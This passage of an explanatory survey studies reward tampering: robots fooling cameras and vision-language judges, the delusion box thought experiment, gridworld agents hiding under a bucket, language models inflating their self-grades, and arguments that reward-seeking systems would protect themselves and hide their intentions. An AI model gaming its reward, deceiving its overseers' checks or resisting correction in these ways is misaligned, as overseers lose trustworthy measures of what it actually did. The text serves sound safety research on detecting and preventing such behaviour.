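| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath trained the agent in the last row for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It mostly failed at the task, so the fact that it didn't block the camera is weak evidence about how learned approval affects camera-blocking.

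MONA can also train an agent to stop blocking the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with a policy that always blocked the camera, the policy learned the intended solution about as quickly as a new agent did.

The researchers also varied the agent's horizon, which is the number of steps of reward it adds up. MONA uses one step, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, though, agents needed longer horizons to solve the task at all. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, but a designer usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered trick takes.

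### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

In the grid, MONA's agent gives up the reward for the second box but loses almost nothing in true performance, because its approval comes from a perfect solution. In a harder task, an agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first looked like a blunder to experts. In 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because the risks it addresses were still limited.

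The overseer also has to base its approval on a forecast. If it waits for the camera's score and then approves the steps that led to it, the robot is again rewarded for blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar failure in a task where a language model reviewed loan applications. Cheating returned when they based the approval on how a fixed model completed the task.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that earn reward in a single step, either. A hand already hovering in front of the ball can collect its reward immediately. Even in the grid, the formula implies that an agent that started with the camera blocked and one box in the hole would push in the other. It would earn 1 at once, and the approval covers only what happens afterwards.

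A more direct remedy is to treat a blocked view as failure. If a box earned nothing when it entered the hole out of the camera's sight, the 14-step trick would earn at most 0.86, less than the 0.94 for the intended solution. Ending the episode whenever anything blocked the view would be too strict, because even in a normal solution, a box that the agent pushes along the bottom row blocks the camera's view of the hole until it drops in.

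Robot arms raise the same difficulty, because fingers cover part of whatever they grasp. A designer could allow this during the attempt but require a clear view at the end. That rule would catch a towel over the lens but not a hovering hand, because the hand looks like it is grasping the object.

### Vision-language models as judges

Having people score a robot's attempts is slow and expensive, so robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models, neural networks that process images and text together. The model receives images of an attempt and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a score.

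*RoboReward* (2026) reports scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model that rated real robot attempts out of 5. It gave a 5 to a failed attempt in which the robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and a 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer successfully. Low scores for successful attempts slow learning, but a robot can exploit high scores for failed ones.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

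Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training. They take a few successful demonstrations (three in simulation) and cut each into clips that start at the beginning and stop at different points. Another vision-language model suggests new wordings, and the method keeps a wording if it improves

TNR + 0.01·TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. In a task about moving a can, the original wording accepted all finished clips and 26.1% of unfinished ones. The new wording accepted no unfinished clips, but only 68.8% of finished ones.

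That can be a good tradeoff early in training. Suppose the robot succeeds in 2% of attempts and the judge makes errors at the same rates. With the original wording, only 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.261), or about 7%, of rewards go to real successes. With the new wording, all of them do, although nearly a third of successes go unrewarded.

The new wording scores 1.0069 on the formula, and the original scores 0.749. But a wording that made the judge reject everything would score 1, almost as high as the new wording. Gumbsch and colleagues found that searches rarely recovered after reaching such a wording, so they repeated the search from different starting points.

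They also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the new wording had a 20% higher success rate than the one trained with the original. It did about as well as a policy trained on a hand-written test of success.

All the clips come from successful demonstrations. Even the unfinished ones show a robot on its way to doing the right thing, so the search doesn't test how the judge reacts to a blocked camera or the wrong object. The wording could also depend too much on one camera's view, so Gumbsch and colleagues suggest using demonstrations from several cameras.

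### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the judge fails to detect that an object is the wrong one. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained the arm's policy on scores from Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight images. They measured the true outcome from the simulated drawers' positions, which Robometer doesn't receive.

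They then ran some of the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts for each row of the table. "Wrong" means the arm opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: correct | Simulation: wrong | Real arm: correct | Real arm: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
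| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate, so a developer who tracked only successes would have missed the problem. On the real arm, the rate of wrong openings was 14.2 percentage points higher after training on Robometer than after training on true completion (95% interval roughly 4 to 25 points).

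Testing the reward model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. For the starting policy, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time, but a wrong-drawer attempt only 54%. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

The wrong openings increased even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Their average score was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best policy when training also penalises departures from the original one. The share of each attempt becomes

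new share = old share × e^(k·r) / (average of e^(k·r) over all attempts)

where r is its score and k is the strength of training. As a rough calculation, give every attempt the average score of its kind, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures, and set k to 2. Correct openings then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong ones from 14% to 23%. Both replace attempts that achieved very little.

A developer can use the same reasoning to run a check before training. The starting policy makes a few hundred attempts, and a person or simulator labels the outcomes. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training should make those failures more common. The predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. In one study, where the arm had to stack a cube, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20%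 to 69%.

For the corrected images in the table, Luo and colleagues used the simulator to return every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, then rendered the images again. An upper drawer that the arm had opened further no longer looked like progress. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved worked badly, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The correction needs a simulator during training, and it probably doesn't correct for a hovering hand, which leaves all the other objects in place.

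### When one action fools two cameras

A second camera probably wouldn't have helped with the drawers. Both cameras would have shown the upper drawer open, and a reward model that confused the drawers in one view could also confuse them in the other. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one.

The probability that an action fools both cameras is

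P(A and B fooled) = P(A fooled) × P(B fooled, given that A is fooled)

Suppose a robot tries hand positions at random, and 10% of them fool each camera. If the errors are independent, 1% fool both. If every position that fools camera A also fools camera B, 10% fool both and the second camera adds nothing.

Even if only 1% of positions fool both cameras, a robot that discovers one during training can learn to use it every time. Independent errors make such a position harder to find but don't rule it out. The two cameras reliably prevent the trick only if no available action fools both. A side camera comes close to this for a hovering hand, because the two lines of sight to the ball meet only at the ball. A robot with two arms might still hold one hand in front of each camera.

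The way the designer combines the two verdicts also matters. Suppose hovering always fools one camera and never the other, while an attempt at a real grasp succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. If the reward is the average of the two verdicts, hovering earns 0.5 per attempt and trying to grasp earns 0.3, so the robot maximises its reward by hovering. If both cameras have to report success, hovering earns nothing, but more real grasps are missed. If each camera independently recognises 90% of real grasps, both recognise only 81%.

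Picking one of the two cameras at random for each attempt gives the same expected reward as averaging them, so hovering would still earn 0.5 on average. Randomisation needs many widely spaced views to work. With the random angles in the earlier example, hovering would earn only about 0.06, and trying to grasp the ball would be better.

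## The delusion box: altering one's own observations

A robot can fool a camera by holding its hand in front of the lens only if it finds an angle that works. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau removed such limits in a thought experiment. They gave ideal agents a delusion box, which can replace an agent's observations with any others, and asked which kinds of agent would use it.

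### A program between the world and the agent

If o_e is the observation that the world sends out, the agent receives

o = d(o_e)

where d is a program that the agent writes. Every action therefore has two parts, a move in the world and a program for the box. At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The household robot could write a d that replaces every camera image with a picture of a tidy flat, or one that leaves the images alone and changes only the reward. Nothing in the outside world can read the program.

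Ring and Orseau model their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives each program a probability and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for working out what even perfect learning and planning would lead to. The four agents differ in what counts as utility and in how they weight the future:

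| Agent | What it maximises | What it would have the box do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives over a fixed number of steps | Set the reward to 1 and leave the rest unchanged |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by observations, as soon as possible | Show the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Show something easy to predict |
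| Knowledge-seeking | The share of possible worlds it has ruled out | Mostly nothing |

Ring and Orseau argue that the first three agents will use the box and that the knowledge-seeking agent will not use it consistently.

For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the box can show the agent a finished job in one step, while doing the job takes 11 steps. Using the box is worth at least P/2, where P is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. Doing the job is worth 1/2¹¹, so the agent should use the box if P exceeds 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001.

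The prediction-seeking agent makes more errors in a complicated world than in a simple one. It makes fewer errors in becoming confident that some kind of box exists than in learning everything about the world outside, and once confident, it can use the box to feed itself a constant sequence of observations. It has the same incentive as the agents that hid in dark rooms, but it doesn't need to find one.

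The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and still see everything else, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

### How confident the agent has to be

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises the argument for the reward-seeking agent with two bounds. Let r be the average reward, below 1, that the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Then

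value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

If the box exists, using it yields the maximum reward of 1, and the first bound counts nothing for the case where it doesn't exist. The second bound counts r if the box exists and generously assumes the maximum reward if it doesn't. The agent will certainly use the box when the first bound exceeds the second:

P > rP + 1 − P

P(2 − r) > 1

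P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent will use the box once P exceeds 0.67 if r is 0.5, or 0.91 if r is 0.9. An agent that already earns a lot by doing its task has less to gain from the box, so it has to be more confident before using it.

The agent may switch before it reaches this threshold. If doing the task earns r whether or not a box exists, not using the box is worth only r, and the condition becomes P > r. The thresholds then fall to 0.5 and 0.9.

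### What the argument assumes

Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau call them "arguments" for "statements" rather than proofs of theorems. The conclusion also depends on assumptions about exploration, cost and planning.

At first, the agent doesn't know that its actions include a program for the delusion box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs, and Hibbard adds that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. But Ring and Orseau also argue, in the same paper, that one of their agents will stop exploring in some worlds. This agent's only aim is to preserve its program, and in their example the world deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it tries a certain action. The agent eventually stops trying that action, so it would never find out if the deletions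 ended. A robot with r at 0.9 and P stuck at 0.6 might likewise never learn enough about the box to want to use it.

The argument also assumes that using the box costs nothing. If it costs c per step, perhaps because the robot bumps into furniture, using the box is worth P(1 − c), and the threshold becomes

P > 1/(2 − r − c)

With c at 0.1, the threshold for r = 0.5 rises from 0.67 to 0.71. For r = 0.9, it rises to 1, so these bounds no longer show that the agent will use the box, even if the agent is certain that the box exists.

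Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent that is certain about the box. The agent can manipulate its reward in every state and always get the maximum of 1, while task actions yield at most r. They prove that manipulating is better than a task action by at least 1 − r, for any discount factor. An agent that takes one task action can still manipulate its reward forever afterwards, so its only sure loss is the difference on that step. A penalty smaller than 1 − r therefore doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate.

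Ring and Orseau consider a more serious drawback in the second half of their paper, where the world can read and rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a working box gets a reward of 1 for as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. They argue this for a special case in which the world can replace the agent with only one alternative, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. In that case, the agent still uses the box, but the danger gives it a reason to protect itself while it does so.

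Finally, these agents choose every action by calculating the reward they will receive. Whether trained neural networks do anything similar is disputed.

### Why a knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all worlds consistent with its history. Ruling out worlds lowers ρ(h) and raises the utility. Only the utility a fixed number of steps ahead counts, so the agent can accept an uninformative walk to reach an informative room.

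Suppose a robot considers eight layouts of a flat equally likely, and all eight contain a delusion box. If the robot looks into a room and rules out half the layouts, ρ(h) falls from 1 to 0.5. After two more such looks, ρ(h) is 0.125 and the robot knows the layout. If it instead programs the box to show a tidy kitchen, it would see the same picture in all eight layouts, so ρ(h) stays at 1.

The same reasoning covers more elaborate programs. If the robot knows d, then d(o_e) can't contain more information about the world than o_e does, so the robot learns at least as much by leaving its observations unchanged. It may still try the box a few times to find out what the box does, which fits Ring and Orseau's cautious claim that the agent will not use it "consistently". Their argument is about an optimal agent that already knows how the world works, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

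This argument fails if the box has its own source of randomness. Suppose it can show one of eight random pictures at each step. After ten steps, the probability of the exact sequence the robot saw is 1/8¹⁰, about one in a billion. Learning the whole layout of the flat would only have lowered ρ(h) to 1/8. By its own measure, the robot does far better with the random box, even though it learns nothing about the flat from the pictures.

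*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls agents that maximise the entropy of their observations *entropy-seeking* and notes that noise distracts them in random environments. An *information-seeking* agent instead maximises its expected information gain. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two definitions coincide when every candidate world is deterministic. Ring and Orseau's candidate worlds are deterministic programs. An agent that considers only such worlds treats a random sequence as a very long fixed one that it hasn't finished learning.

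In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show that an information-seeking agent doesn't count noise as information. In the example, all eight layouts give each random picture a probability of 1/8, so seeing one leaves the layouts as likely as before. The information gain is therefore zero, as it is for the tidy kitchen picture, and this agent has no lasting reason to use either kind of box.

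Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But the robot's owner wants a tidy flat, and an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to tidy it. Hibbard objects that a knowledge-seeking utility function is too specialised and proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead.

### Tomatoes and a bucket

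*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small version of the delusion box that ordinary agents could use. The agent waters tomato plants in a garden by stepping on them, and at each time step every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent's reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, while a separate performance score, which the agent never receives, depends on how many actually are.

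One cell in the garden represents a bucket that the agent can put over its head. While the agent stands there, every tomato looks watered, so it gets the maximum reward, but the plants keep drying. A freshly watered tomato has an even chance of being dry after about 23 steps, and only about 5% would still be wet after a full episode of 100 steps.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward by altering their observations instead of watering the tomatoes, and both had poor performance scores. The designers had built the bucket into the test, but the agents learned to use it during training. Random moves could take an agent to the bucket, and the reward then reinforced going there, so neither agent needed anything like AIXI's planning.

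The researchers ran each kind of training 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C in particular was unstable. If they ranked the runs by reward, they may have discarded some in which the agent never found the bucket. That could make the behaviour look more consistent than it was.

Leike and colleagues raise an objection to their own test. The agent has no way to know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters every plant, since both would make all the tomatoes look watered. The agent could discover a difference by walking away, because the tomatoes would stay wet under a sprinkler but look dry again without the bucket. But its reward only makes leaving the bucket unattractive, and gives it no reason to treat the difference as evidence of a mistake.

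The researchers reply that designers will make such mistakes in real systems too, and that an agent should ideally work out what the designers intended. They suggest letting agents learn about the reward of a situation without being in it, for example from human feedback. Someone outside the bucket could then tell the agent that the tomatoes are dry.

### Language models in the garden

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these tests into text and gave them to four language models from 2025. At each step, the model received a grid of symbols, its last four observations and actions, and a choice of four directions. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, with these average scores:

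| Model | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes really watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

GPT-5-mini's visible score was almost four times its real one, which means it spent much of its time in the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct watered the most tomatoes, and its two scores were identical in all five batches of episodes, so it apparently gained nothing from the bucket.

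Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps as consistent with exploiting the observations. But they left any mention of tomatoes, a goal or a reward out of the prompt so that the models wouldn't recognise the test and imitate safe behaviour. A model might have gone to the bucket because the symbol looked like a destination, or stayed there because it saw nothing left to do in the grid. The scores show that the models ended up with altered observations, but not that they were seeking reward.

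In another of their tests, on whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent but misleading safety score. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. A high visible score in the garden could also come from a misunderstanding.

Çağatan and Zhao did check the effect of missing instructions in a boat race, where the intended goal is to complete laps but an agent can also earn reward by moving back and forth over one arrow tile. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told, so the missing instruction explained only part of the failure. They didn't repeat this check with the tomato task.

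They also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on four of the tasks, again leaving out the tomato task. In the boat race, models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth, which raised their visible reward to about 22 but left their hidden score near zero. Before training, they had scored badly on both measures. Training on the visible reward might therefore make language models more likely to use the bucket too.

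### When the model writes its own reward

Africa and Ting gave two language models something even closer to a delusion box. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered a question and then graded their own answer between 0 and 1. The researchers trained them under three conditions:

- In the control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer, and the model gave no grade.
- In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the outside score.
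- In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was its reward.

Each training run lasted 500 rounds. When Llama summarised news articles under the self-grade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, its accuracy was about 0.20.

For summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in the self-grade condition and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added about 0.37.

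Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. An agent that can use the delusion box while working on its task won't necessarily abandon the task.

If a model sometimes writes 0.7 and sometimes 0.9, training favours 0.9 because it gets more reward, so the models didn't have to understand where their reward came from.

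### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues restate the case against reward maximisers for future AI systems. They argue that under mild assumptions from a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward tampers with the reward mechanism. Here the agent changes the reward stored in a computer's memory rather than altering a camera image. Ring and Orseau's box also covers this case, because their reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation.

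Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent could learn to tamper with its reward even if it has never tried before. They compare it to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and, once it is a strong adult, can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI system that understands computers could similarly notice that every past success ended with a high number in a certain memory location. "Good work brings reward" and "a high number in memory brings reward" both fit its training. They lead to different actions only when the system can write to that memory, and Bengio and colleagues argue that the second is then the correct generalisation.

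Like Ring and Orseau, they expect such a system to protect itself. It would need to keep its computer running and stop people from undoing the change. They therefore expect it to hide its intentions until it has enough power to tamper safely.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought during training but doesn't necessarily become what the agent wants. If a robot receives reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away. The robot could know that a delusion box would raise its reward and still not want to use it.

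This objection is consistent with the mathematics. The policy with the highest reward may well use the box, but training doesn't necessarily find that policy, and a network that has never used the box has never been rewarded for using it.

The discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* is about which learning algorithms do produce agents that optimise reward. One contributor argues that meta-learning makes the essay's claim fail even for methods that only adjust a policy. In meta-learning, training produces a network that itself contains a learning algorithm. For example, a network trained on many different games might do well by learning to find out what earns reward in each new one, and it could do the same with a delusion box.

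How directly Ring and Orseau's argument applies also depends on the type of agent. It applies almost directly to an agent that uses a world model to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward, even if the agent has never used the box, as long as the model correctly predicts what the box does.

The experiments don't settle the dispute, because in both cases the agents could try the manipulation during training. Even if the essay is right, training should strengthen a habit of standing in the bucket or writing high grades once an agent has earned reward that way. A more direct test would be to train agents in a garden without a bucket, let them learn what buckets do, and add one only after training ends.

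## Rocks and diamonds: rewarding estimated states instead of observations

Buckets and delusion boxes can help an agent get reward because its reward depends on what it observes. Outside a simulator, a designer can't reward the true state of the world, but can reward an estimate of it. An estimate that draws on the agent's whole past should be harder to fake than a single image.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

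Everitt and colleagues study this idea in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four cells above and to the right of it. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area.

Two special cells alter that view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to a visible cell, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

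The intended solution is to step up and then right, which pushes the real diamond into the goal area. From then on the agent earns 1 per step. Suppose the agent instead takes 12 steps to collect four fake diamonds and walk to the goal area, where it then earns 4 per step. Over 30 steps, it earns 29 with the intended solution and 76 with the fakes. Collecting the fakes earns more in any episode of 15 steps or more. Everitt and colleagues worked out this incentive theoretically and trained no agents.

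### Following the arrows

To find such incentives, they draw *causal influence diagrams*. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a circle for a fact about the world, and a diamond shape for a reward. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the grid world, two paths lead from an action to a reward:

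action → position of the real diamond → observation → reward

action → pictures on the lens → observation → reward

The agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Only events on a path from an action to a reward can meet both conditions. The designer wants the agent to use the first path, but the agent can also use the second.

An incentive can't exist without a path, however capable the agent is, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. If fake diamonds earned nothing, for example, the arrows would stay the same but the incentive would be gone. Both remedies that Everitt and colleagues propose for input tampering work this way. The reward still depends on observations, but the designer tries to make sure that faking an observation no longer raises it.

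### One episode under two remedies

Suppose the agent has taped four fake diamonds to its lens and walked to the goal area, leaving the real diamond where it was. The latest image shows four diamonds in the goal area, so a reward based on that image is 4.

A *history-based reward* depends on all the agent's actions and observations so far. The history includes four visits to the cell that adds fake diamonds, so the designer can write a reward function that returns 0 here.

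Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable history-based reward exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. (A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history.) In their argument, the designer rewards the agent only while its actions match that policy. In the grid world, this means rewarding an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops.

That proves little about practice, because a designer who already knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function has to recognise a finished task however the agent completed it, which is difficult when the agent can change how its observations relate to the world. In a random or unfamiliar environment, the observations also have to contain some information about the task, or no policy could complete it reliably.

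A *belief-based reward* depends on the agent's estimate of the hidden state. The agent needs a predictive model that forecasts future observations under different plans and condenses the past into a belief state, such as a probability for each possible arrangement of diamonds. In this episode, the agent saw the real diamond outside the goal area before it altered its view, and it hasn't pushed the diamond since. A good model still places the diamond outside the goal area, so the reward is 0.

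Training the model to predict observations teaches it to keep track of the real diamond because the agent can clear its lens. If the model represented the four fakes as real, its prediction of what the agent would see after clearing the lens would be badly wrong. If the pictures were permanent and no later observation depended on the real diamond, this training would not teach the model to keep track of where the diamond was.

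The designer also has to interpret the belief state correctly. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another lists the possibilities in the opposite order and encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models and the reward function stayed the same, the function would reward the wrong outcome. In a neural network, the belief state may be thousands of numbers with no labels.

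### Hibbard's guessing games

The belief-based reward comes from Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a learned model. He argues that an agent with such a utility function needs accurate observations to do well, and he illustrates this with two tiny worlds.

In one example, a hidden switch keeps its position for three steps out of four and takes a random position on the fourth. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on the three predictable steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to overwrite its view, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5.

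In the other world, the agent has to match a variable it never observes, which it must infer from two variables it does observe. On each step there is a 1% chance that the usual pattern breaks, so an agent that stopped observing would gradually lose track of the hidden variable. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model won't use the box.

Both worlds reward correct guesses, so observation is valuable by design. But a robot rewarded for estimating that the flat is tidy benefits from new information only if it could change what the robot does next. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations.

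The method requires some prior knowledge of the world. The agent first learns its model during a training period, under a separate utility function. The designer's description of what matters, such as "the variable that isn't observed" or a person's name and photograph, then has to match something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning. Hibbard presents the two worlds as examples and doesn't prove that the approach works in general.

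### Learning what to value from rewards

Hibbard's designer also has to specify which states are good. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) let the agent learn this from its rewards. ("Wireheading" means getting reward by interfering with the reward signal.) The agent considers several utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every state, and treats its rewards as evidence about which one is right.

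Without further precautions, the agent will tamper with the evidence. In one example, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. If it loses and rigs its reward sensor to report 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent would then conclude that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1.

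Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state s, the agent has two forecasts of the reward r. One, B(r | s), is the probability that its sensor will report r. The other, C(r | s), is the probability of r according to its beliefs about the utility functions. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state that the action could lead to. With the rigged sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. Among the permitted actions, the value of action a simplifies to

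V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and utility functions u. The reported reward has dropped out of the formula. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was rigged to report the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule allowed the restricted agent to choose only states with an intact sensor.

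The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. It requires that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is intact and that at least one action passes the test. For the agent to learn the right utility function, the sensor must also stay intact unless the agent deliberately alters it. The rule allows some altered sensors, such as one stuck at 0 when the agent is in the neutral position, but the agent gains nothing from this because the reward there is already 0.

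Everitt and Hutter also show that rewarding states does not by itself stop an agent from rigging its sensor. The sensor is part of the world, so its reading is also a property of the state, and an agent whose utility function is that reading would rig the sensor. This utility function fits every reward the agent could receive, so no evidence can rule it out. The designer has to exclude it or give it a very low probability from the start.

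### When the estimate is wrong

The main objection to belief-based rewards is that the model also learns from observations. If it fails to detect that the agent has altered them, the agent still gets rewarded for the alteration.

Suppose the household robot's reward is the probability its model assigns to the flat being tidy, currently 0.2. The robot holds a photograph of a tidy flat in front of its camera. If the model correctly treats the image as a photograph, the image provides no evidence about the flat, and the probability stays at 0.2. But suppose the model treats the image as a view of the flat. If it assigns a 100% chance to a tidy flat looking tidy and a 5% chance to an untidy flat looking tidy, the probability rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.83.

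A robot that learns by trial and error would repeat the trick, and it would have a reason to keep the photograph up, because lowering it would reduce its reward. A robot that plans with its model might come to believe that raising the photograph tidies the flat, since every later observation fits that belief as long as the photograph stays up. Lowering the photograph would correct the model, but the robot sees no reason to do so.

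An agent might even protect a mistaken model on purpose. Everitt and colleagues describe how an action can affect the reward by changing the agent's later model and, through it, the agent's later actions. If the agent foresees that a new model would lead it to pursue something else, it may have an instrumental goal to keep the old one, errors included.

One reply is to have the agent choose each action as if its present model would guide all its later actions too. Everitt and colleagues show that no causal path then runs through future models to the reward, so the agent has no reason to preserve or corrupt them. The result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Planning this way removes the motive for keeping a wrong model, but the model may still be wrong.

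Another reply is to give the reward only when the history clearly shows that the task is finished. The robot would then have to put the photograph down and drive through the rooms. This is better than relying on a single image, because a trick has to survive every later check. But somebody still has to write a reward function that distinguishes a proper inspection from a staged one, and a capable robot might learn to stage inspections.

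### Rewards stored in blocks

These remedies come from formal analysis. For experiments, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a 3D simulator in which an agent can change its own reward. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores the reward. Pushing one block corrupts the next reward, and pushing the other corrupts all later ones. This is not strictly input tampering, because the agent changes the reward after the program has computed it.

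The agent's task is to collect apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Agents trained on the stored reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used the simulator to test a remedy that needs no state estimate. The agent learns from approval and looks only one step ahead, as in MONA, the later method from the camera-blocking tests. With ordinary approval, the agent receives a score for the action it has just taken, so if it shoves the blocks, it corrupts the score that should have discouraged the shove.

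*Decoupled approval* separates the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other. It trains only on the answer to that request.

For example, suppose collecting an apple should score 1 and shoving the blocks should score 0, but a shove adds 50 to the score the blocks store. The agent picks each action half the time.

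| Action the agent learns about | Average score, ordinary approval | Average score, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Collect an apple | 1 | 1 + 25 = 26 |
| Shove the blocks | 50 | 0 + 25 = 25 |

With decoupling, shoves inflate both averages by the same 25, so the true difference of 1 remains. Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for corruption that adds the same amount whatever the agent asked about, but they think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If shoving the blocks raised only the scores for shoving, the averages in the example would be 1 and 25, and the agent would learn to shove.

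They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value was ever off by more than 10. Most of the results are averages of two training runs:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
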